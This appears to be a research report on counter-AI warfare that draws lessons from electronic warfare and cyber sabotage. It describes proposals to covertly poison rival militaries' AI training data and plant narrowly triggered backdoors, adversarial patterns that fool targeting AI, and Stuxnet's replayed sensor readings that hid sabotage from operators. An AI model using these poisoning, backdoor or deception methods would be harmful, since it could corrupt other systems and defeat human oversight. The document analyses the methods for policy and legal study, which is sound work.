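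China is pursuing capable AI as well as countermeasures. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Liu Guozhi, a PLA general, calling military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), presents integrating AI into the force as the key to the PLA's goals. The PLA has also requested advanced American-designed chips. All of this fits much better with the claim that countermeasures complement capable AI than with the claim that they can replace it.

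### American programmes and proposals

Most publicly named American programmes are defensive. DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) studied how to make models harder to fool. TrojAI, from the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, studied how to find backdoors. DARPA's SABER attacks American battlefield AI, but only to test it. The same skills would also help in attacking foreign models, as with the Chinese testing software.

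A few documents suggest American interest in attacking rival AI. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered in 2016 how an enemy might turn autonomous weapons against their owners, and a later task force on counter-autonomy released an executive summary in 2020. The bibliography of the Australian essay in The Forge lists a 2023 American report called *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques*. These documents don't establish that the United States has a weapon designed to attack AI models, though any such programme would probably be secret.

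Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, thinks the United States needs a formal doctrine of AI countermeasures. In a March 2025 opinion piece for the defence news site C4ISRNET, he takes as his model the foil strips that British aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. He proposes four approaches:

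- polluting the data that Chinese language models learn from, for example by giving American weapons misleading names that also belong to celebrities or household goods;
- studying how Chinese development teams communicate, in order to predict flaws in what they build;
- exploiting the biases of China's leaders, such as Xi Jinping's hurry to modernize;
- disabling the hardware, by burning out chips with microwaves or cutting the power and cooling of data centres.

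The most convincing proposal is to attack a data centre's electricity and cooling, because every data centre needs both and the pumps are rarely protected. Range is a problem for the microwave weapons, which de Caro says can burn out electronics at about three miles. Misleading names are less promising, because his examples come from keyword searches, where "Goatsucker" and "Tonopah" bring up the F-117 stealth fighter. A language model uses the surrounding words to work out which meaning applies, so an ambiguous name would probably confuse it less than it would confuse a search engine.

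### Comparing the spending

Public sources do not contain enough information to compare what any country, including China and the United States, spends on counter-AI with what it spends on building AI. The closest figures are estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, reproduced in The Forge, of how much countries pledged to defence research on AI each year between 2018 and 2022.

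| Country | Defence research on AI, billions of US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.8–2.5 |
| China | 0.3–1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 0.4–0.5 |
| Germany | 0.2 |
| France | 0.1 |

Even these estimates are uncertain, as the width of the first two ranges suggests. They also predate the recent growth in military AI and don't list counter-AI separately. Such numbers need to be used carefully, because The Forge reports that China spent $242 billion on AI in 2022, but its own table gives almost exactly that figure for China's entire defence budget.

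Counting programmes would not show the scale of preparation, because one programme may be a small research contract and another a weapon in mass production. Jammers, decoys and cyber units also have separate budgets, and most of them would exist even if nobody used AI, so a military could be well prepared to defeat enemy AI without any spending labelled as counter-AI.

### The case for smaller powers

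The essay in The Forge makes the fullest case for smaller powers to choose counter-AI. It argues that Australia lacks the money, talent and industry to catch up with the leaders, and should therefore specialize in making their AI unreliable. The essay associates China and Russia with attacking an enemy's AI in advance, and the United States and Britain with protecting their own. It recommends combining the two approaches, as it says Israel and Singapore do.

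The essay concedes that a full programme of this kind "demands the same resources as AI development itself", and probably as much time. If so, counter-AI wouldn't save a smaller country the resources and time needed to compete, which counts against the claim that it can substitute for matching a rival's AI.

The essay proposes starting with two cheaper methods. A "data desert" is an area where the enemy's AI gets little usable information, because Australian forces jam sensors, send false signals, stay off the radio and remove military doctrine from the internet. "Inverse logic" means behaving in ways the enemy's AI is unlikely to expect, such as making false fleet movements or flying drones that imitate flocks of birds. Both cost little, mainly because they reuse old forms of concealment and deception. The essay reports no trial of either, and it acknowledges that an AI faced with erratic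 behaviour might react aggressively and make a crisis worse. Allies might also object to deliberate gaps in what Australia discloses.

In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, a 2026 article in the Taiwanese navy's journal, Chang warns that the PLA's new wargaming AI can fill in missing information about the military situation. This could defeat Taiwan's practice of hiding its forces so that they survive the start of a war. Chang recommends polluting the AI's data and deceiving it with false moves, but also wants Taiwan to build AI tools for its own commanders. If he is right about what the Chinese systems can do, feeding them false information will work better than withholding information.

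### When fooling a model counts as an attack

A countermeasure that fools a targeting system may redirect its fire, possibly towards civilians. The laws of war allow ruses such as decoys and false radio messages, and the side that fires a weapon is normally responsible for where it lands. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks whether responsibility should sometimes pass to the side that fooled the system. The sunglasses in the title have a pattern that an enemy's AI misreads.

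Whether a countermeasure counts as an attack or a ruse changes what the side using it has to do. If it is an attack, that side must direct the violence only at military targets, take precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If it is a ruse, the side must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to make that comparison. Kwik worries that when the law is unclear, each side will call the other the attacker and neither will protect the civilians.

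He proposes to decide by what the user of the countermeasure intends and can foresee:

| Aim of the countermeasure | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a weapon on its owner's forces | A hidden trigger makes a drone treat friendly tanks as hostile | Yes |
| Turn a weapon on civilians | Patterned bags make a gun turret fire at people in a market | Yes, and possibly a war crime |
| Make a weapon waste its shots, wherever they land | A pattern makes the AI see tanks that aren't there | Yes, if the user can reasonably foresee the harm |
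| Make a weapon less accurate in general | Corrupted data causes random errors | Yes, if the user can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Hide from a weapon | A patch on a uniform stops the AI from detecting the soldier | Usually not |

Where a pattern is placed therefore matters a great deal. One that draws fire into empty desert, as the decoys did at Zhurihe, endangers no civilians, but the same pattern on a block of flats could make its user an attacker, even if they only wanted the enemy to waste ammunition.

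Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by legal experts. Under the manual, someone who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if they intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate fire, those duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer the duties in both cases, because the owner often cannot notice the manipulation before the weapon fires. This seems right where people cannot see the pattern, since otherwise nobody who could prevent the harm would have a duty to weigh it. The owner would still have to test and monitor the weapon and guard against manipulation it could reasonably detect. Neither the manual nor Kwik's proposal is binding law.

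Hiding raises the separate problem of perfidy, the war crime of harming an enemy after gaining its trust by pretending to have legal protection, for instance by wearing a red cross. A pattern might make an AI label soldiers as Red Cross staff. Kwik leans towards thinking this isn't perfidy, because a machine has no trust to betray, but he thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if the false label persuades a human operator to call off a strike. He also doubts that making an AI detect nonexistent civilians on a roof amounts to using human shields, since no real civilian is in danger.

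### Poisoning as covert action

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of rivals' military AI during peacetime. The Lieber Institute, a West Point centre on the law of war, published the article. Under Title 50 of the US Code, the president would have to formally approve the operation and notify Congress, but the government would not acknowledge it publicly. An intelligence agency would lead, with technical help from the military.

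Conti thinks the best way in would be through a person with access to a foreign laboratory, contractor or data store, though he admits this is also the hardest and riskiest. He sees an opening in the number of Chinese AI researchers who train in the United States. But he also notes that more than 90 percent of the Chinese students who take AI doctorates there stay afterwards, which means few end up in the Chinese laboratories he wants to reach. He says poisoning costs the attacker little and the victim a lot, but gives no figures. He claims only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood" that a model misidentifies objects.

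He accepts that the rival might keep using the damaged AI and blame the United States if the AI killed civilians, and that poisoning could reduce trust in AI everywhere. His main safeguard against civilian deaths is to design triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations.

Narrowing Conti's triggers protects civilians better, but under Kwik's approach it also strengthens the case for holding the United States responsible as the attacker once the weapon fires. A backdoor is the most likely to count as an attack, because its author controls when and how the model fails. Poisoning a model long before its owner decides where to use it is less likely to count, because the person who poisons it usually can't foresee a particular harm.

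Retaliation may be the more serious objection. Conti says the United States is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its military and defence contractors use open-source, commercial and foreign data. He wants the country to prepare defences alongside the covert operations, but poisoning a rival's data first would give that rival a reason to do the same before those defences were ready.

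## What does electronic warfare show about how long an advantage lasts?

Almost no attacks on AI models have been recorded in wartime, but armed forces have jammed and deceived each other's radios and radars for generations. Their experience shows how fast an opponent adapts and the resources it needs to do so.

### Window over Hamburg

Window was the British code name for the foil strips that de Caro takes as his model. A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength sends back a large echo. The German Würzburg radar, which guided night fighters and anti-aircraft guns, used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres. Strips about 27 centimetres long therefore filled its screen with echoes that looked like bombers.

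Britain had the strips ready in the spring of 1942 but did not use them for more than a year. Commanders feared that Germany would copy them as soon as the first ones reached the ground, and Britain's own night-fighter radars were just as vulnerable. German engineers had already tested the same thing under the name Düppel, but Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped the work for fear that Britain would hear of it. Both sides were therefore holding back a weapon that the other already had. Churchill agreed to use Window in July 1943, when Germany had few bombers left in the west and Britain had a less vulnerable radar on the way.

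On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and each crew threw out a bundle of about 2,000 strips every minute. German controllers could no longer guide a fighter to a particular bomber, and the radar-directed searchlights and guns lost their targets. Britain lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 percent. At the loss rate of earlier raids on Hamburg, about 6 percent, it would have lost about 48. The bombing of the city over the following days killed tens of thousands of people.

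The protection from Window began to shrink almost at once. In the next three large raids on Hamburg, Britain lost 2.2, 3.6 and then 4.1 percent of the bombers it sent, although a thunderstorm caused some of the losses in the last raid, on 2 August. Germany first responded by changing tactics. Pilots of single-engined fighters looked for bombers by eye against the fires and searchlights, a method Germany had tried over Cologne three weeks before Window appeared. Controllers stopped guiding fighters one at a time and instead broadcast the position of the whole bomber stream, which the cloud of foil helped them follow.

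Germany's technical answer took longer. It gave its night fighters a new radar, the SN-2, whose wavelength was more than three metres, so strips cut for the Würzburg hardly affected it. Many fighters had it by early 1944. On 30 March Britain lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, though moonlight and a long straight route also helped the defenders. Then in July 1944 a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake with an SN-2 on board. Britain examined the radar and soon had strips of the right length.

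Window was most effective for a few days, and after about six months it gave bombers much less protection from fighters. It remained useful against the older gun-laying radars, which stayed in service. Germany would have taken longer to recover if it had not already tried the new tactics and begun work on the new radar.

### American guided weapons in Ukraine

Russia's jamming of American weapons is unusually well documented. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments that Ukraine's military prepared between autumn 2023 and April 2024. Ukrainian officials agreed to discuss them because they hoped to get better weapons, which gave them a reason to stress the failures of the ones they had.

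The steepest fall was in the accuracy of Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers itself by GPS to coordinates entered before firing. According to the Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times article, 55 percent of the shells hit their targets in January 2023 and 6 percent in August, based on a record of nearly 3,000 shells. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. If the price of a shell stayed the same, the fall in accuracy should have raised that cost about ninefold instead of sixfold, so at least one of these figures is rough.

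The later hit rates are also the least certain, because Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and observers did not see where many of them landed. Jamming may not have been the only reason accuracy fell. Programming each shell took time, and the Kyiv Post suggests that crews in a hurry may have skipped steps. Guided shells from other countries also became less accurate, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Still, the gunners trusted the trend enough to stop using the American shells, and the United States stopped sending them.

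Unlike Excalibur, JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, recovered from jamming. Ukraine first used it in February 2023, to Russia's surprise, and its hit rate dropped within weeks. In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered a version that was harder to jam. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, it was above 60 percent for much of the year, so judging JDAM by July alone would make jamming look more effective than it was.

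Both weapons have a backup called inertial navigation, which measures the weapon's acceleration and works out its position without any outside signal. The weakness of this method is that small errors build up. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, then after t seconds:

position error = ½ b t²

Without GPS, doubling the flight time quadruples the error. The US Air Force says that about half of JDAMs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS. Without it, about half should land within 30 metres after flights of up to 100 seconds, if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position. In Ukraine, bombs missed by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Losing GPS alone should not cause the largest misses. The Kyiv Post suggests that Russia may have spoofed the signal, so that bombs steered by false positions, or that Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft may have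 been unable to pass on all the data the bombs needed.

The GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft, did much better, with nearly 90 percent hitting their targets. The Ukrainian assessments attribute this to the bomb's small surface area, which makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That would help it survive air defences, but it does not explain how its guidance worked despite jamming. A version that the manufacturers adapted for launch from the ground performed badly in Ukraine, so the launch method evidently mattered. Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and finished the assessments the following April. The 90 percent figure covers less than half a year, and Russia may have had little time to study the bomb.

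The reason Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, resists jamming is clearer. It has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map, so it has other ways to find its position when the satellite signal is jammed. Russian air defences still shot some of the missiles down.

Simple weapons can also resist jamming. Ukraine's command asked for unguided M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and use no signal that can be jammed. It also sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets. One official said the guided rockets had become "completely ineffective", but the Ukrainian government still considered them effective. They could miss by 15 metres or more, which is enough to miss a narrow pontoon bridge but may not matter against a large depot.

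Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for about two weeks. JDAM's first few weeks fit the estimate for weapons, but the GBU-39's record does not. A forecaster who calculated one half-life for all weapons would miss the difference between weapons that depend on a single signal and those that do not.

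### Russia's Kometa antennas

Russia faces the same problem when Ukraine jams satellite navigation. Its main defense is the Kometa, an antenna made of several small elements, which it fits to guided bombs and Shahed attack drones. The more elements the antenna has, the more jammers it can block.

A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, depending on the direction it comes from. With two elements, a processor can delay one signal until the jammer's part of it lines up with the other, then subtract. The jammer disappears, while signals from satellites in other directions mostly survive. With N elements, the processor multiplies each signal x by an adjustable weight w and adds the results:

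y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Suppose that jammer k produces the pattern a₁(k), a₂(k), … a_N(k) across the elements. To cancel it, the processor needs weights for which:

w₁a₁(k) + w₂a₂(k) + … + w_N a_N(k) = 0

Each jammer in a different direction adds one equation of this kind. The processor chooses N weights, and with up to N − 1 equations it can always find a solution in which the weights aren't all zero. With N independent equations, the only solution is to set every weight to zero, which also blocks the satellite signals. An antenna with N elements can therefore cancel up to N − 1 jammers. *Single-Antenna-Based GPS Antijamming Method Exploiting Polarization Diversity* (2020) gives the same limit, and adds that large arrays are bulky, expensive and require a lot of computation.

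The rule gives an upper limit. Subtracting a jammer's signal also removes the signals of satellites in nearly the same direction, and a strong enough jammer can overwhelm the receiver before any subtraction takes place. But several jammers in the same direction count as only one, so Ukraine has to spread its jammers out.

Militarnyi (2026), a Ukrainian defence news site, dates the first eight-element antennas on Russian bombs to March 2024 and the first 12-element ones to April 2025. By 2026 Russia was widely using 16-element antennas. In September, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that drones with 20-element antennas were due that month. By 9 October the news agency UNN (2026) was reporting Shahed drones with 32 elements.

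| Elements | When reported on Russian weapons | Most jammers it can cancel | Jammers needed, each in a different direction | Antenna parts at $7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Before March 2024 | 3 | 4 | $28 |
| 8 | March 2024 | 7 | 8 | $56 |
| 12 | April 2025 | 11 | 12 | $84 |
| 16 | By 2026 | 15 | 16 | $112 |
| 32 | October 2026 | 31 | 32 | $224 |

The $7 price comes from The Insider's *Russian military antennas contain Taiwanese and Irish-made components* and covers only the passive part of each element; the processor and assembly cost extra. Size is also a burden. A 32-element antenna from Harxon, a Chinese company that has reportedly supplied Russia, is 39 centimetres square, weighs up to 6.5 kilograms and draws up to 90 watts, according to Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model*. Harxon says the antenna can suppress 31 sources of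 interference at once, which is the theoretical maximum.

Going from 16 antenna elements to 32 adds about $112 of parts to a drone. Intelligence officials and experts estimate that Ukraine needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed (Livingstone, 2026, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*). A jammer can work night after night against every drone in range, so Ukraine doesn't have to buy 16 more for each drone, while Russia loses an antenna with every drone it sends. But Russia chooses where to attack, so Ukraine would need dense clusters of jammers everywhere it wants to protect, including many places that Russia may never target.

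Russia has also ordered more than 100,000 Kometa modules, according to *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even the Gerbera, a cheap drone that Russia uses mainly as a decoy, has begun to carry a 12-element antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, told RBC-Ukraine that the first Gerberas had no protection and that four-element antennas are now out of date on Shaheds.

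### What the bomb craters show

Better antennas should make bombs more accurate. In December 2026, Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data-journalism outlet, looked for evidence of this in satellite pictures. Its article, *Russian guided aerial bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026* (Drozdova, 2026), compared craters near the town of Selydove in 2025 with craters near Huliaipole, on another part of the front, in 2026. Ukrainian troops usually shelter in the lines of trees between fields, so a bomb that lands in an open field has probably missed.

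Fields covered about 69 percent of the Selydove area. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 218 of the 704 craters would have been outside the fields. Drozdova counted 285, or 1.3 times as many. Near Huliaipole, this ratio ranged from almost 2 to about 3.5 between May and July 2026. It fell slightly during those months, which may mean Ukrainian jamming was catching up.

The two ratios are less comparable than they look. At Selydove, the ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had missed the fields, because 704 divided by 218 is 3.2. The 3.5 at Huliaipole was possible only because fields cover a larger share of the ground there. Drozdova acknowledges that comparing the same place in both years would have been sounder, but the front had moved. She also doesn't know where the Russian crews were aiming. If they aimed at tree lines more often in 2026, the ratio would have risen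 without any improvement in guidance.

However, even the lowest figure for 2026 is well above the figure for 2025, and a soldier near Zaporizhzhia told Texty.org.ua that bombs used to fall mostly in fields but have become far more accurate. Accuracy has therefore probably increased. The timing is consistent with the antennas having caused this, but the pictures can't prove it. Drozdova concludes that jamming a 32-element receiver takes interference from at least 32 directions, and that Ukraine can't provide this along the whole front.

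### From radio links to machine vision

Satellite navigation takes a drone to fixed coordinates. To hit a moving target, an operator usually has to see through the drone's camera and steer it by radio, and that link can be jammed too. One response is to improve the link. In Euromaidan Press's *Ukrainian drones adopt focused antennas to slip by Russian detection*, a Ukrainian serviceman says that bombers and small attack drones now carry antennas that concentrate the signal in a narrow beam. The beam makes the link stronger and harder for Russia to detect.

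Fibre-optic cable replaces the radio, so the drone gives off no radio signal to detect. The drone unwinds a glass thread as it flies, and light in the thread carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. But the drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less room for explosives. It can also fly no further than the thread reaches, and the thread can snag on trees and wires. Ukraine soon built such drones too. Neither side found an electronic countermeasure, so both turned to physical ones, such as hanging nets over supply roads and shooting at the drones with shotguns.

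Machine vision also removes the need for the thread. Ukraine's pixel-lock needed an operator to choose the target before the drone flew into the jamming. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has gone further. It began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, some of which find, select and strike targets without an operator.

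Jamming was a large part of the reason for putting AI on these drones. As drones depend more on machine vision, decoys and other attacks on it become more useful.

Russia used autonomous drones against Kyiv on 2 December 2026. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs that day. They killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president, said that two layers of electronic warfare protected the city, one blocking satellite navigation and the other blocking radio control. He said on Facebook that autonomous drones were now striking Kyiv practically "at random" (translation by UNITED24 Media).

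Whether the jamming worked depends on what Russia wanted. It probably failed if the attack was meant to frighten Kyiv's residents, but it may have stopped Russia from hitting particular power stations or headquarters if those were the targets. Beskrestnov credits the jammers with the scattered pattern of strikes, but we can't tell from the damage whether the drones selected the wrong targets or Russia meant to hit the city centre. Jamming also prevented operators from calling off a strike, and that loss of human supervision matters for alignment.

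Poor aim may not last either. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts see the recent daytime attacks as a way for Russia to train and calibrate its autonomous systems. Drones are easier to shoot down by day, so Russia would be accepting more losses now to improve their guidance later.

Jamming can't stop these drones, so Ukraine has to shoot them down. It makes its own jammers but imports the missiles that are effective against Shaheds. It also flies cheap interceptor drones, some of which cost as little as $2,000, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026). Ukraine's defence minister said in May that interceptors were shooting down twice as many Shaheds as at the start of the year, while the number of interceptors in service had more than doubled. On those figures, Ukraine shot down more Shaheds because it fielded more interceptors, not because each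 one became more successful.

Russia tried to protect its Shaheds from interceptors with rear-facing cameras and air-to-air missiles, and then fitted the drones with jammers. In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that he called the remaining 20 percent an awful situation for Ukraine.

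### Denial by a supplier

In February 2026 the American company SpaceX cut Russian troops in Ukraine off from Starlink, its satellite internet service, without any jamming. The troops had been using unofficially obtained terminals to communicate at the front and to control some drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others from working in Ukraine.

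A better antenna would not have helped the Russian troops, because the signal still reached them but the network blocked their terminals. They could try to get terminals onto the approved list by fraud or switch to another system, but they could not restore the service through their own engineering. SpaceX also needed no equipment near the front.

This kind of denial works only against an opponent who depends on a supplier that one controls or can persuade. It can also hurt a friend. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Russia's antennas also depend on foreign suppliers, though less strongly. According to Militarnyi, Ukrainian intelligence has identified 37 foreign components in the Kometa, 28 of them American. Russia still gets the parts despite sanctions, because a chip that has already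 changed hands can't be switched off the way an account can.

### What carries over to AI

Starlink is the closest parallel for military AI that runs in the cloud. The company that hosts the model can cut off a user immediately. A military with its own copy of the weights avoids that risk, which is one reason to accept a somewhat weaker model that it can run itself.

Excalibur, like KataGo, performed much worse against a determined opponent than its ordinary results suggested. The shell could land within four metres of its target at a range of up to 50 kilometres, but jamming made that accuracy almost irrelevant. Storm Shadow's use of several navigation systems also supports the advice to give military AI independent sensors.

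Britain's dilemma over Window applies only partly to attacks on AI. An attack that makes a model fail in an obvious way shows the owner what to fix, so a state may want to save it for an important moment. But some attacks are harder to notice than Window was. German radar operators could see at once that something was wrong with their screens, while an analyst who receives a slightly slanted assessment from a poisoned model may put it down to an ordinary mistake. Because the victim can't start adapting until it notices the attack, this kind could stay effective much longer than jamming usually does.

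AI defenders also have nothing like the N − 1 rule, which lets a Russian engineer calculate how many more jammers an antenna can cancel with 16 extra elements. Nobody can count the inputs that will fool a neural network, and retraining KataGo against one ring attack left it vulnerable to others. A military can therefore spend heavily on making a model robust without knowing how much protection it has gained.

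Repairs could spread faster in AI than in electronic warfare, because an engineer can copy a corrected model to thousands of machines in a day, while Russia has to build and fit every new antenna. But attackers can copy their methods just as easily. A flaw in a widely used model may also affect every user at once, whereas a jammer affects only the receivers within its range. Institutions can also delay repairs. JDAM's improved version arrived about three months after the bomb's first use. Ukrainian officials blamed bureaucracy for delays in fixing their weapons, while an American official said, without giving an example, that some solutions had taken only hours or days.

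Distance is the main limit on comparing electronic warfare with AI. Jammers and decoys work against drones, shells and sensors near the fighting, so the record from Ukraine is a good guide to AI mounted on weapons. But much of the advantage that states hope to gain from AI would come from models that write software, analyse intelligence or design weapons in data centres far from any front. Jammers cannot reach those models, so an opponent would have to attack them by other means.

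## What does cyber conflict show that electronic warfare does not?

A cyber attack can reach a computer far from any front, including one that trains or runs an AI model. Unlike jamming, it can also do damage for months before the owner notices. But it takes much more preparation than jamming, and it may work only once.

### Secret flaws and early access

Unlike jamming, a cyber attack usually needs a flaw in the target's software, and the most useful flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to those who could fix them. Huntley and Shives's *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* describes both sides as racing to find such flaws, because an attack depends on methods the defender doesn't know about. Once someone discovers the attack, the software's maker can send a fix to every user. By contrast, a jammer is still useful after the enemy knows about it.

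The attacker also has to get into the target's network beforehand, which can take months or years. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) discusses Ben Buchanan's argument that states break into each other's networks in peacetime partly to protect themselves. The victim can't easily tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack, because the same software can do both. Buchanan thinks this makes conflict more likely. Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers, is less worried, suggesting that leaders find cyber attacks too provocative early in a crisis and less effective than ordinary weapons later on.

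Cyber conflict also differs from electronic warfare because rivals often run the same software. A government that finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, whose fix will protect the rival's hospitals and ministries as well as its own. Or it can save the flaw for an attack and leave both countries exposed. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware was spreading through hospitals and businesses around the world using a flaw that one of the tools exploited. Britain had worried that Germany would copy Window, but Germany would have had to manufacture the foil, whereas attackers could reuse the NSA's code directly.

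### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a program that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Natanz, the Iranian plant where centrifuges enrich uranium. It used four zero-days, according to Bellovin in *The Economics of Cyberwar*. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analyzed the code and found two different attacks. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), he considers the earlier attack about ten times as complex as the later one.

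The earlier attack interfered with the system that kept Iran's unreliable centrifuges running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the pipes so the others could keep working. If too many centrifuges in one group were cut off, the gas pressure rose and another valve let out the excess. Siemens controllers, each responsible for up to 984 centrifuges, read the pressure sensors and operated the valves.

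Stuxnet took over these controllers and placed itself between Iran's control program and the equipment. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure, which put more stress on the spinning rotors. Iran's program kept running on the false readings, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong and the automatic alarms did not go off.

The later attack changed the speed of the rotors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 turns a second. Stuxnet ordered them up towards 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited 27 days, and then ordered them down towards 2 for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings that should have alerted the operators. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube is:

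σ = ρv²

Here ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed of the wall. Raising the speed from 1,007 turns a second to 1,410 multiplies the stress by (1,410 / 1,007)², or almost two. At the higher speed the wall would move at 443 metres a second, about the most an aluminium rotor can withstand. The motors may not have reached that speed in 15 minutes, but Albright and his co-authors think the rotors could still have spun fast enough to break.

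### What Stuxnet achieved and what it cost

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had nearly 8,700 installed. Officials told Albright and his co-authors that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year, so Iran lost slightly more in a few months than it might normally lose in a year. Stuxnet is the most likely cause, but nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm it. Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

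Early estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program were as high as three to five years, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, but later ones were a matter of months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes the security company Kaspersky Lab as suggesting five years or more. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the Cornell scholar Rebecca Slayton estimates less than three months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests that Iran may even have benefited. The shorter estimates fit the production figures much better.

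Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Much of the attackers' money went on intelligence, because the details of how Iran ran its centrifuges were mostly in engineers' heads rather than on computers. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, reproduces an estimate that well over half of the development cost went on hiding the attack. To disguise the damage as ordinary unreliability, the attackers had to build a working set of centrifuges and test the code on real uranium gas.

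If those figures are right, the cost-exchange ratio (what one side spends compared with what the other must spend to offset it) was about ten to one against the attackers. The attack may still have been worth the money. Slayton finds both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so a three-month delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what Stuxnet cost. She stresses that all these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude. She also thinks the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and led it to build up its own cyber forces.

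Stuxnet went undetected for about three years, whereas German radar operators noticed Window on the first night. Stuxnet's effects continued after its discovery because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment.

### fast16 and false calculations

Another sabotage program, fast16, altered calculations instead of machinery. The first analysis, *fast16* (April 2026) by the security company SentinelOne, dates the code to 2005 and shows that it tampers with high-precision engineering software. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two of the target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

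fast16 changed these programs as the computer loaded them, but it affected the results only in particular simulations of high explosives. In the versions that Symantec describes most fully, the simulated material had to be denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when explosives compress it, as in a nuclear bomb. One version then reduced the simulated pressure in proportion to the density, from its true value at 30 to 1 percent of it at 60. If ρ is the density:

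false pressure = true pressure × (1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30)

At a density of 31, the pressure is about 3 percent too low, and at 33 it is about 10 percent too low. David Albright, who also studied Stuxnet, told the journalist Kim Zetter that errors of 1 to 5 percent would probably not have looked unusual. Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers might have spent months trying to correct a design that was already sound. Symantec is less sure that they would have been fooled, because an expert might notice that the altered pressures didn't fit the other results.

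Engineers who checked a calculation by repeating it on another computer would often have got the same wrong answer, because fast16 spread through the local network. It could also tamper with up to ten versions of the calculation software. Its makers apparently added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong.

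The analyses establish what fast16 was built to do, but not how much harm it did. Albright thinks the target was Iran, though he can't rule out North Korea or Syria. The United States or an ally probably built it, since a leaked NSA tool contained an instruction for its operators to ignore fast16 if they came across it. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, but Zetter points out that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005 and reached Iran in 2007.

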